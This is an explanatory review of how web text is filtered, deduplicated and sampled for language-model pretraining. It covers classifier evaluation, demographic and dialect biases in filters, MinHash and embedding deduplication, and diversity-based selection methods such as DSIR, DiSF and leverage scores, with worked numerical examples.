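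The experiment shows that presentation affects the score, so someone could restyle poor or malicious text to get it past a filter. It is weaker evidence that the classifiers are wrong about ordinary pages, because a rewrite can also remove clutter and reorder a muddled explanation, and a reader might reasonably rate the result higher. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and that their figures are approximate.

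They also had three people rate each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, so the large model's ratings may already be too high before a small model copies them. The sample was not typical, though, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. A constant difference of 0.77 points would not affect the ranking either, but a cut-off of 3 would admit pages that people would rate nearer 2.

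### Testing the ranking

Reflection's team needed a classifier that ranks pages well across the whole range of scores, because it planned to repeat better pages more often. The team first tried the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small, hand-picked set of clearly good and clearly bad web pages. The set was deliberately difficult and included well-written pages on taboo subjects.

The team measured the results by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen good page scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose two good pages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three bad pages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The good page scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a good and a bad page, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

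The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an AUC of 0.65 for DCLM's classifier and 0.52 for FineWeb-Edu's, which is barely better than chance. The team then wrote its own prompt for a strong language model, had the model label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and trained a small classifier on the labels. They chose the pages so that rare formats and pages of middling or high quality were more common than in a random sample. They also trained fastText on the same labels to separate the effect of the labels from that of the classifier.

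| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | fastText, Reflection's labels | Reflection's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked pages (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary web pages, against the judge's labels (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Order of about 100 pages, against another judge's ranking (correlation) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

New labels improved fastText's results on every test, and a better classifier improved them further. But only the hand-picked test is independent of Reflection's judge models. On ordinary pages, a classifier trained to copy the judge has an advantage over classifiers trained for other purposes. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, was trained to find educational pages, and a well-written page may have no educational value.

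A classifier's agreement with a judge doesn't guarantee a better model, and DCLM found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for choosing training data. Reflection therefore tested the classifiers mainly by training models. Each classifier sorted the same English web corpus into quality tiers, and the team repeated the better tiers more often on a fixed schedule. It then trained a "ladder" of models of increasing size on each resulting version of the corpus.

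The team expressed the results as compute efficiency, which compares the compute that two recipes need to reach the same loss. It fits a curve to the losses of the baseline models, *L(C)* = *aC^b* + *c*, where *C* is training compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations), *c* is the loss that the curve approaches as compute grows, and *b* is negative. If a new recipe reaches loss *L* with compute *C*, then:

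compute efficiency = (compute at which the baseline curve reaches *L*) / *C*

For example, an invented baseline might have the loss curve *L* = 0.4 + 0.1 × *C*^(−0.2), with *C* in units of 10^21 FLOPs. One unit of compute gives a loss of 0.5. If a new classifier's data gives a loss of 0.494 for the same compute, the baseline would need about 1.36 units to match it, so the compute efficiency is 1.36. A 1.2% reduction in loss can thus be equivalent to about a third more compute. The team treats changes of less than 5% in compute efficiency as noise.

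Reflection's classifier had an average compute efficiency of 1.35 across the ladder, relative to DCLM's classifier. The ratio is based on loss on held-out general web text, so it does not measure benchmark performance, which can move in the opposite direction when a filter changes. Reflection checks benchmarks separately and rejects any change to its training recipe that worsens them.

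## Whose writing the filters remove

Filters can remove one group's writing more often than another's, even though no rule or quality classifier uses an author's identity. This can happen because people in different occupations and regions publish different kinds of pages, and because people write in different dialects. Critics of filtering often add that the way a group writes causes the unequal removal, and that models trained on the remaining text serve that group worse. There is strong evidence that removal is unequal, partial evidence on its causes, and very little evidence on how it affects models.

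### Matching pages to the people behind them

A crawl records almost nothing about who wrote a page, so Lucy and colleagues used pages on which website creators describe themselves. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and paired each such page with a random page from the same site. They used the about page to identify the site's creator and tested the filters on the random page. Their dataset, AboutMe, covers 10.3 million websites.

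The researchers sorted the about pages into 50 topics, each labelled with its most typical words, such as "fashion, women". A classifier separated 2.6 million individuals from 7.7 million organisations. A language model picked out the roles individuals gave themselves, such as "realtor" or "composer". A program that recognises place names assigned a country to 6.5 million sites, and the country was right for 91% of a hand-checked sample. The researchers left out race and gender because few about pages state them.

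They then ran ten filters: Gopher's rules, four classifiers with different reference sets, a small model that scores pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, and four language identifiers. Gopher's limits are fixed, so a group's removal rate is the share of its pages that fail. The other nine filters give scores, and dataset builders choose different cutoffs, so the researchers compared a lenient cut, which removes the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, with a strict one, which keeps only the highest-scoring tenth. A filter that treated all groups alike would remove 10% of each group's pages at the lenient cut and keep 10% at the strict one. The language identifiers CLD2 and langdetect gave so many pages the same top score that only one cut was possible for each, which removed 5.2% and 8.7% of pages respectively.

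| Websites | Pages removed by Gopher's rules |
|---|---|
| Topic "fashion, women" | 47% |
| Topic "online, store" | 40% |
| Topic "law, legal" | 19% |
| Jewellery designers | 42% |
| Counsellors | 16% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Southern Asia | 30% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |
| Organisations | 28.3% |
| Individuals | 25.9% |

The gaps between topics and between occupations are much wider than those between regions. A third of the fashion pages broke the length rule, compared with 13% of the legal pages. A quarter of the fashion pages broke the repetition rules, compared with 9% of the legal pages, and a fifth had too few of the required English words, compared with 5%.

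A filter's effect on the makeup of the finished corpus depends on the ratio between retention rates. Gopher's rules kept 53% of fashion pages and 81% of legal ones, so fashion shrank by about 35% relative to law. They kept 69% of Eastern Asian pages and 74% of Northern European ones, a relative loss of about 7%. The most quoted regional result is that CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to drop an Eastern Asian page as a Northern European one, but it dropped few pages overall. If it removed 4% of the Northern European pages, it would remove 9.6% of the Eastern Asian ones, and Eastern Asia would lose about 6% relative to Northern Europe. Losses of this size are small for one filter but add up when several run in sequence.

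The classifiers' scores reflected their reference sets. A copy of GPT-3's classifier, whose reference set included pages linked from Reddit, kept 38% of the pages of people who called themselves correspondents at its strict cut and removed 33% of home inspectors' pages at its lenient cut. A classifier with only Reddit-linked pages as its reference set kept 43% of game developers' pages at its strict cut. Occupations that the public rates as prestigious scored slightly higher on all five filters built from reference texts, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. Pay had a detectable link with scores on only two of the ten filters.

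Lucy and colleagues had predicted that the filters would favour organisations over individuals, because organisations can afford editors. Instead, the strict cut of the GPT-3-style classifier kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages. Part of the reason is that businesses dominate the product-heavy topics, but individuals also scored higher within most topics on every scoring filter except one. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

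The researchers also tested whether a country's gross domestic product correlated with its scores. Three filters showed a weak correlation, which disappeared when they left out China, a very large economy that is often the most heavily filtered country. Total GDP is a limited measure of wealth because it depends on population as well as income, so a test using income per person might give a different result.

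### Banned words and dialect

Worries about unequal removal began with C4's list of banned words, originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and elsewhere rebuilt C4 with and without the list for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, since a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

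The team grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Among 22 kinds of identity term, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in removed documents. The team read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. So the list mostly caught what it was meant to, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and dating.

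To identify dialect, the team used a classifier trained on 60 million geolocated tweets matched to census data on race and ethnicity. The list removed 42% of the documents that the classifier labelled African American English, 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English.

Later work casts doubt on the exact size of that gap. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same classifier to twelve corpora and asked three native speakers of African American English to read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. The readers found recognisable features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore includes both real dialect and junk with similar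 vocabulary. The list still seems likely to have some effect on the dialect itself, because a separate tool that detects 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", found every one of them less often after the list was applied.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of documents in African American English and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English lower scores. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, which is surprising because Wikipedia's writing is formal. But the documents in African American English were about a third shorter on average, and many filters give longer pages higher scores, so length could account for some of the difference.

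Educational classifiers seem to remove far more text in African American English than word lists do. Deas and colleagues' classifier labelled about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American English, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu classifier must therefore have kept these documents at very roughly a thirtieth of the rate for all documents. The estimate is rough because the FineWeb figure comes from a sample and the labels contain many errors.

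Filters also affect which people the text is about. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, traced about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five Common Crawl samples. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference set removed more of the mentions of Western men (15.1%) than of Western women (12.7%). Much of the gap in the word list's removals may come from subject matter, since the most common occupation among the Western women whom the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed was pornographic actor.

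### Topic, layout or language variety

A page may fail a filter because of its subject, layout or variety of English, and these often go together. Lucy and colleagues tried to separate them with regressions, which estimate how much one trait changes a page's score when the others stay the same. The traits were topic, region, page length, whether an individual or an organisation ran the site, and whether it was based in one of five mainly English-speaking countries. The table shows the differences between pairs of otherwise similar pages, calculated from the published coefficients and measured in standard deviations of each filter's scores.

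| Difference in score | GPT-3-style classifier | fastText | CLD3 | CLD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring topic over lowest | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| British site over Asian site | −0.07 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Page twice as long | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Individual over organisation | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variation explained by all traits | 12.4% | 17.5% | 6.1% | 0.9% |

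Topic affects the quality classifier's scores most, and an Asian site scores no lower than a British one when their pages match in topic and length. With the language identifiers, a gap between British and Asian sites remains after adjusting for topic and length, and for CLD2 it is as large as the gap between the best and worst topics. Topic, region and page length together leave most of the variation in scores unexplained in every case, so other traits of the pages matter more.

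The cause of the language identifiers' low scores is less clear. The regions with the lowest scores also had the most paragraphs that the identifiers classed as not English. When the researchers read such paragraphs, they found that some were in English but full of the names of local people, places and products. Others were in another language, on pages that switched between languages or repeated the text in translation. The regressions include no measure of how much of a page is in a second language, so they can't separate these two causes.

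Topic explains only part of the regional gap under Gopher's rules too. The topic "quality, equipment" covers 29.2% of Eastern Asian sites, and the rules removed 32% of its pages. If the rules had removed the other Eastern Asian pages at the worldwide rate of about 28%, the region would have lost about 29% of its pages, but it lost 31%. Other product-heavy topics or the language of the pages may explain the rest.

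*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) used a replica of GPT-3's classifier to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The newspapers all used the same website template, so the type of page was nearly constant. Schools scored higher if they were large or in urban areas with expensive homes and many graduates.

Each factor had a modest effect. Suppose one school has 1,600 students in a wholly urban county, where half the adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000, and another has 200 students in a wholly rural county, where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Under the published coefficients, the first school would score about 13 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100: 6.9 points for location, 2.1 for education, 2.0 for home values and 1.8 for size. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation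 between schools.

Subject had larger effects here as well. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. When Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's mark did. But their regression on schools did not adjust for the subjects each newspaper covered, so rural papers may score lower because they report on different things, not because their students write differently.

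The removal can still do harm when topic is the cause. A home inspector's website is about home inspection, so a classifier that gives that subject a low score removes home inspectors' writing whatever their style. The remedy is different, though, because treating dialect more fairly would not bring those pages back.

### Whether models then serve these groups worse

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* predicts that models will do badly on text by and about the people whose pages the word list removed, but its researchers did not train models to test this. Lucy and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues, and Deas and colleagues also measured filters and corpora but not the models trained on them, a step that Stranisci and Hardmeier left to future work.

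In its one experiment on a trained model, the C4 team took a question-answering model built from one pretrained on C4 and asked it 294,000 questions. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. The model's answers leaned towards favourable views of Jewish people and unfavourable views of Arab people. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The team says it did not show that the difference in the text caused the difference in the answers. The experiment also concerns only the opinions in the text that C4 kept, not those in the pages its filters removed.

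There is evidence for parts of the chain. Deas and colleagues cite studies in which language models discriminated against speakers of African American English, though those studies do not trace the behaviour to filtering. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues as showing that filtering on identity terms can make a model worse for the community concerned. Models might learn a dialect from examples, as they learned to read tables in the extraction experiments. But tables are not speech, and the table pages made up 20% of the tokens in those experiments, while African American English makes up about 0.1% of the documents in C4 even when the word list is not applied.

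A direct test would be to train two models on the same number of tokens, one from a corpus with the filter and one from a corpus without it, and compare their loss on new text from each group. That text would have to come from a source other than a filtered crawl. For African American English, it could come from the transcribed conversations that Deas and colleagues used to test their filters. Because the corpora differ so little, the experiment would probably need several training runs of each model to tell an effect from chance.

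### Reasons to leave the text out

Much of the text that filters remove would be of little use for training a model. Lucy and colleagues found product lists among pages with low English scores. These lists had probably come from pages that relied on pictures. The text of a jewellery shop's website may be a hundred captions and prices, and the jeweller would not obviously benefit if a model were trained on it.

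Keeping more crawled dialect text might not represent its speakers well. Of the C4 texts that contained features of African American English, Deas and colleagues' readers judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents that the classifier labelled African American English shared substantial passages with rap lyrics. The readers also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, although they agreed little on which ones. Deas and colleagues warn that adding more such text could increase these distortions, and also privacy risks if the community has no say in collecting it. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English, so the benefit they have in mind is that models understand the dialect better, not that they imitate it.

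Some writers would rather be left out of training data. Ziems and colleagues note that many never consented, and Lucy and colleagues accept that removal can suit a creator who objects to the use of their work. But this is a weak defence of existing filters, which don't take consent into account. They remove willing and unwilling writers alike, and keep the text of many who would object.

### Audits and other remedies

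The simplest proposal is to measure whose writing a filter removes. Stranisci and colleagues want builders who release a word list to publish how often it flags text about different groups, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest a standard set of tests that anyone could run on a new filter. Lucy and colleagues released the AboutMe data and their copies of the filters, which makes one such test possible. But Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release their filters in a form that others can run. They single out Dolma, whose makers checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English, as an exception.

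Audits of filters can mislead if they calculate rates from the wrong set of text. Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters on sentences that mention gender or region. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, counting only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. These rates show the word list's share of the flagged sentences for each group, not how often it removes sentences about that group overall. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and the word list flags 77 of the first hundred and 49 of the second. The word list's rate would be higher for the first group by the study's measure, but it would remove only 0.77% of all sentences about that group, compared with 4.9% for the second.

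The same researchers had two students read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. That suggests the filters are too strict, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two readers can't represent the public.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends that dataset builders document the text they exclude as well as the text they keep, and that they stop filtering with word lists. The first recommendation requires little more than storage. Researchers could measure what the word list removed from C4 only because they had a version from before it was applied.

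Language checks could work on paragraphs instead of whole pages. Consider a museum page with 300 words in English followed by the same text in Korean. The page's English score may fall below 0.65, so a page-level filter would discard both halves, while a check on each paragraph would keep the English and drop the Korean. This would help with translated pages, but less with writers who switch languages inside a sentence. Language identifiers are also less reliable on short text, so a paragraph full of Korean names may fail on its own even if the whole English page would have passed. A builder could reduce that risk by keeping a doubtful paragraph when those around it are clearly English.

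None of these steps adds writing that the crawl lacks. Gururangan and colleagues recommend deliberately collecting text from people and genres that web corpora underrepresent, and abandoning the idea that any corpus is general-purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a precedent in the multilingual model BLOOM, whose developers held events where language researchers listed websites worth crawling. Deas and colleagues want speakers of African American English to be involved in the same way. They also want benchmarks to include the dialect, because developers choose their filters by benchmark scores and the usual tests contain hardly any of it.

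## Removing near-copies and sampling for variety

Rules and classifiers score each page separately, while deduplication compares pages with one another so that each text counts only once. Without it, a model trains a thousand times as much on a text with a thousand copies as on a text that appears once. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 copies of one press release and 1,000 different blog posts of the same length. Deduplication reduces the press release from half of the tokens to about 0.1%.

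*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes the training text of the multilingual model BLOOM, cites research showing that deduplication improves a model's performance on later tasks and reduces how much of its training text it memorises. Li and colleagues add that repeated pages use training tokens that could go to rarer knowledge. Even after CuraWeb's pages had passed every filter and exact copies had been removed, removing near-copies cut the collection from 23.3 billion pages to 8.0 billion.

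### Hashing

The method that needs the least computation finds exact copies with a hash function, which turns each text into a short code of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same code and different texts almost never do, so a program can compare the codes instead of the full texts. For CuraWeb, this step used a standard hash function called SHA-256. The method misses near-copies because changing a single character produces an unrelated code. For example, if a page prints the current date in its footer, captures from different days will not match.

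MinHash finds near-copies by breaking each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs on either. Two versions of a recipe that share 180 of 220 distinct runs have a similarity of 0.82. Comparing full lists of runs for billions of pages would take far too long, so MinHash gives every distinct run a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number on each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity, because the run with the smallest number is equally likely to be any of the 220, and 180 of those are on both pages. Repeating this with 100 different numberings gives each page a signature of 100 numbers, and about 82 of them would match for the two recipes.

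Even with signatures, there are too many pages to compare every pair. Locality-sensitive hashing divides each signature into bands and compares two pages only if at least one whole band matches. With 20 bands of 5 numbers each, the chance that two pages with similarity *s* match in at least one band is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰.

| Similarity of two pages | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
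| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The bands therefore act as a fairly sharp cut-off, which builders move by changing the number and size of the bands. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) counted two pages as duplicates only if MinHash matched them and their edit similarity was also above 0.8. Edit similarity is high when few changes turn one text into the other.

The same paper describes a way to find long passages that recur inside otherwise different pages. A program builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Positions that begin the same passage end up next to each other in the list, so a single scan finds all the repeated passages.

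A poorly chosen deduplication method can remove pages that aren't duplicates. The ROOTS builders first used SimHash, which gives similar texts similar codes. It largely ignores word order, so long documents tend to look alike, and the builders found false matches among them. For documents longer than 6,000 characters, they instead used a suffix array to find shared passages. On average, 21.67% of the data by bytes was duplicated.

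### Copies that differ in their details

Comparing word runs works poorly for pages that a site generates from one template. For example, two 100-word pages about sales tax in different states might be identical except for every tenth word. About half of their five-word runs would contain a changed word, so the pages would share about 50 of 150 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.33. The bands described above would match them only about 8% of the time.

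Li and colleagues found many such pages after MinHash had run, including tax-rate pages for each jurisdiction, salary calculators for each state and reference sheets for colour codes. Some groups held hundreds of thousands of pages, and in the most extreme group 99.96% were duplicates. The other common type was the same page crawled at different times, with changes just large enough for MinHash to miss.

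Embeddings find both types, because pages with nearly the same meaning get nearly identical lists of numbers. The usual method groups pages into clusters, measures the cosine similarity of pairs within each cluster (1 means two embeddings point in the same direction) and deletes one page of any pair above a cut-off such as 0.95. Li and colleagues object to the fixed cut-off because the same score means different things with different embedding models, and because specialist pages score high against each other when they merely share a technical vocabulary. They had GPT-4o label pairs of pages in narrow bands of similarity and tested four embedding models on them. Jina-v3 was wrong about more than 40% of the pairs in the high bands. They chose embeddinggemma-300m, whose scores tracked the labels best.

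CuraWeb's "soft" deduplication then removes a page only if it is similar to more than one other page. The program works through each cluster in batches. Each page in a batch adds penalty points to the similar pages not yet processed, with more points for greater similarity, up to 8 per match. If two pages in the same batch are almost identical, only the earlier one adds points, so copies do not multiply the penalty. The program removes a page once its total reaches 10. For example, it keeps a page on eigenvectors that gets 6 points for a similarity of 0.97 to one other page, but removes an Ohio salary calculator that gets 14 points for a similarity of 0.98 to two others.

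| Similarity | Points per match | Wrong removals, single match | Wrong removals, soft version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Every band improves, but more than a quarter of the removals in the highest band are still wrong. The table also leaves out near-copies that the rule fails to remove. A page with only one near-copy can never reach 10 points, so the soft rule keeps both pages.

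Semantic deduplication removed 19.4% of the pages that remained after MinHash. Li and colleagues designed the soft version partly to protect technical text, yet technical text lost the most by their counts. The share of STEM pages rose from 20.4% to 25.1% after MinHash, then fell to 19.5% after semantic deduplication. The retention rates come from combining these shares with the page totals.

| Deduplication step | STEM pages kept | Other pages kept |
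|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 42% | 32% |
| Embeddings, soft version | 63% | 87% |

Some of the STEM pages may have been calculators and conversion tables that should have been removed, but the researchers did not report how much of the loss came from wrong removals.

They also trained models without the semantic step and found that performance fell. Other experiments with embedding-based deduplication had worse results, but they removed far more text. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) kept a quarter of C4 with a method called SemDeDup, and the resulting models did worse on average than models trained on all of C4. Another team tuned SemDeDup to keep half of FineWeb, and training on that half gave a score of 44.0%, compared with 45.1% for a random half. Removing clear template copies seems to help, but using the same tool to meet a token budget probably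 deletes useful pages too.

### Matching a target corpus

Deduplication only removes repeats. Several other methods choose the training set as a whole, so a page's chance of selection depends on the other pages in the set.

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, describe DSIR, which selects pages so that the result resembles a target corpus. It counts the single words and two-word sequences on each page and sorts them by hash into 10,000 buckets. From sample texts, it estimates how often each bucket occurs in the target and in the pool. Each page then gets a weight:

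*w* = (probability of the page's counts in the target) / (probability of the same counts in the pool)

Finally, DSIR draws pages at random, without repeats, with probability proportional to each page's weight. An ideal quality classifier ranks pages by the same ratio, but it keeps every page above a cut-off, so those pages stay in the same proportions as in the pool. DSIR's sampling instead brings the proportions close to the target's.

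Xie and colleagues used DSIR to select 100 million documents from The Pile in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. They continued pretraining an existing model, RoBERTa, for eight specialised tasks, using each task's own texts as the target. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 83.8 with DSIR, 83.5 with text that experts chose by hand and 82.6 with random choice. For a general model trained from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target, DSIR beat random choice by 2–2.5% on a collection of language tests.

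The choice of target matters, though. When the researchers tested each task with the least suitable of the eight selections, F1 fell by 6% on average and by 30% in the worst case. Fan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Diversified File Selection*, found a similar weakness in general models. They kept 1.5% of the files in a cleaned public corpus, SlimPajama, and trained a 560-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, repeating the selected text five or six times. Compared with random selection, DSIR with Wikipedia and books as the target raised accuracy on OpenBookQA's science questions from 16.8% to 18.5%, but lowered it on two common-sense tests, from 31.6% to 27.8% on HellaSwag and from 64.7% to 59.3% on PIQA. Wikipedia and books apparently contain little of the knowledge those two tests require.

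### Thinning out crowded regions

Density sampling needs no target. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate how crowded the embedding space is around each page by adding up its similarity to every other page. A smoothing setting controls how far away a neighbour can be and still count. An approximation makes this fast enough for large corpora. They then sample each page with probability inversely proportional to its crowding estimate.

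If 1,000 nearly identical hotel listings each have a score of about 1,000, and 10 pages on lighthouse lenses each have a score of about 10, a lens page is 100 times as likely to be chosen as a listing. Since there are 100 times as many listings, each group contributes about the same number of pages. This sampling goes further than deduplication because it also reduces the weight of pages that are merely on the same subject.

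The researchers compared 19 ways of selecting text from C4, using 170 pretraining runs and 111 tests of the finished models. Every model trained on 524 billion tokens, so smaller selections were repeated more often. On their scale, 0 means as good as a model of the same size trained on all of C4, and 100 means as good as the next larger model trained on it. These are the scores for models with 800 million parameters.

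| Selection | Share of C4 kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model whether the page is informative | 20% | 33.0 |
| Density sampling | 20% | 2.8 |
| Random choice | 20% | −6.5 |
| SemDeDup | 25% | −20.5 |
| Lowest loss under an existing model | 20% | −32.7 |

Density sampling matched the performance of the full corpus with a fifth of the text, but quality scoring did much better. At 60 million parameters, density sampling scored −2.1, no better than random choice, which scored −0.2. Models trained with density sampling predicted ordinary C4 text better than those trained with any other method, as one would expect from a method that tries to cover the whole pool.

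### Adding new directions

A set of pages can be evenly spaced and still lack variety if its embeddings, which are arrows in a space with hundreds of dimensions, all lie close to a few directions. Fan and colleagues call this dimensional collapse. They measure it by calculating the eigenvalues of the set's covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount the pages vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the pages vary mainly along a few directions.

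Their method, DiSF, builds a set of pages whose feature covariance matrix has eigenvalues as equal as possible. Calculating eigenvalues for every possible addition would be slow, so DiSF uses a simpler measure. When the features have a standard scale, the sum of the squared differences between the eigenvalues and their mean equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix minus the number of dimensions. DiSF splits the corpus into batches, starts each batch with a random page and repeatedly adds the page that makes the sum of squared entries smallest. In the 560-million-parameter test, DiSF averaged 43.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for random choice and 40.4% for DSIR.

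DiSF still has to recalculate the matrix for every candidate page. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace its criterion with the leverage score, a measure from statistics. Let *X* be a table with one row for each of the *n* pages selected so far, each row an embedding of length 1. The leverage score of a candidate page with embedding *z* is:

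ℓ(*z*) = *z*ᵀ (*X*ᵀ*X* / *n* + *λI*)⁻¹ *z*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula is easier to read as a sum over the eigenvalue directions:

ℓ(*z*) = sum over all directions *i* of (*z*'s projection on direction *i*)² / (*f_i* + *λ*)

The *f_i* are the eigenvalues of *X*ᵀ*X* / *n*. They add up to 1 because every embedding has length 1, so each one works as a frequency, the share of the selected set that lies along its eigenvector. A page scores high if its embedding points in a direction that is rare in the set so far.

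In a two-dimensional example, 90 of 100 selected pages point along one axis (say, cooking) and 10 along the other (chemistry), so the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. If we ignore *λ*, a new cooking page scores 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and a new chemistry page scores 1 / 0.1, or 10. A page on the chemistry of baking, halfway between the two axes, has a squared projection of 0.5 on each and scores 0.5 / 0.9 + 0.5 / 0.1, or about 5.6.

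The score is also the proportional increase in the squared volume that the set spans when a page is added. It equals det(*G* + *zz*ᵀ) / det(*G*) − 1, where *G* is the matrix in the brackets and det(*G*) is the squared volume before the addition. In the example, det(*G*) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Adding the chemistry page's term raises the determinant to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, which is 11 times as large, so the score is 11 − 1 = 10.

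Scores change as the set grows. After ten more chemistry pages, the frequency of chemistry is 20 / 110 and a new chemistry page scores 5.5. Once there are 90 pages of each type, every page scores 2, so the method no longer favors either type.

Ma, Huang and colleagues run this in batches of 1,024 pages, adding the highest-scoring pages in small groups until they have selected 40% or 50% of each batch. Each round uses one matrix for all the candidates, so selecting from one crawl took 3.03 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 217.28 hours for DiSF.

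They also argue that the leverage score detects rare material that DiSF misses. DiSF's criterion penalises a page roughly in proportion to the frequency of its directions. Suppose three directions have frequencies of 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. The first candidate page lies five-sixths along the rarest direction and one-sixth along the most common, and the second is split equally between the two less common directions. DiSF narrowly prefers the second because it penalises the first heavily for its common part. The leverage score favours the first, at about 84 to 52.

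### How much variety improves the scores

Ma, Huang and colleagues compared the selections using several measures of variety, including the Vendi score, which gives the effective number of directions in a set. The score is *e* raised to the power of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the set's similarity matrix, after scaling them to add up to 1. The entropy is the sum of −*f* ln *f* over all the scaled eigenvalues *f*. The set of 90 cooking pages and 10 chemistry pages has a Vendi score of 1.38, and a set with equal numbers of each has a score of 2.

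The researchers then selected from about 200 billion tokens of rule-filtered and deduplicated web text. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of each selection. The accuracy figures are averages over seven common-sense and science benchmarks.

| Selection | Vendi score (40% kept) | Accuracy, 40% kept | Accuracy, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage scores | 203.8 | 48.91% | 48.17% |
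| DiSF | 186.6 | 48.35% | 47.83% |
| DCLM's quality classifier | 178.9 | 50.21% | Not reported |
| Density sampling | 177.8 | 47.98% | 47.51% |
| Random choice | 168.1 | 47.66% | 47.66% |
| DSIR | 167.7 | 44.84% | 46.86% |

When half the pool is selected, leverage scores beat random choice by only half a point. The headline figure is their 1.31-point lead over DSIR, the weakest method in the comparison. Their lead over random choice grows to 1.25 points when the selection is stricter.

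Another result in the paper gives a rough idea of the noise. Two models trained on the same classifier-selected web text, mixed with slightly different selections of program code, averaged 51.53% and 50.10% on these seven benchmarks, none of which tests code. That 1.4-point gap makes a half-point gain hard to trust, although leverage scores did beat the other variety-based methods at both selection rates.

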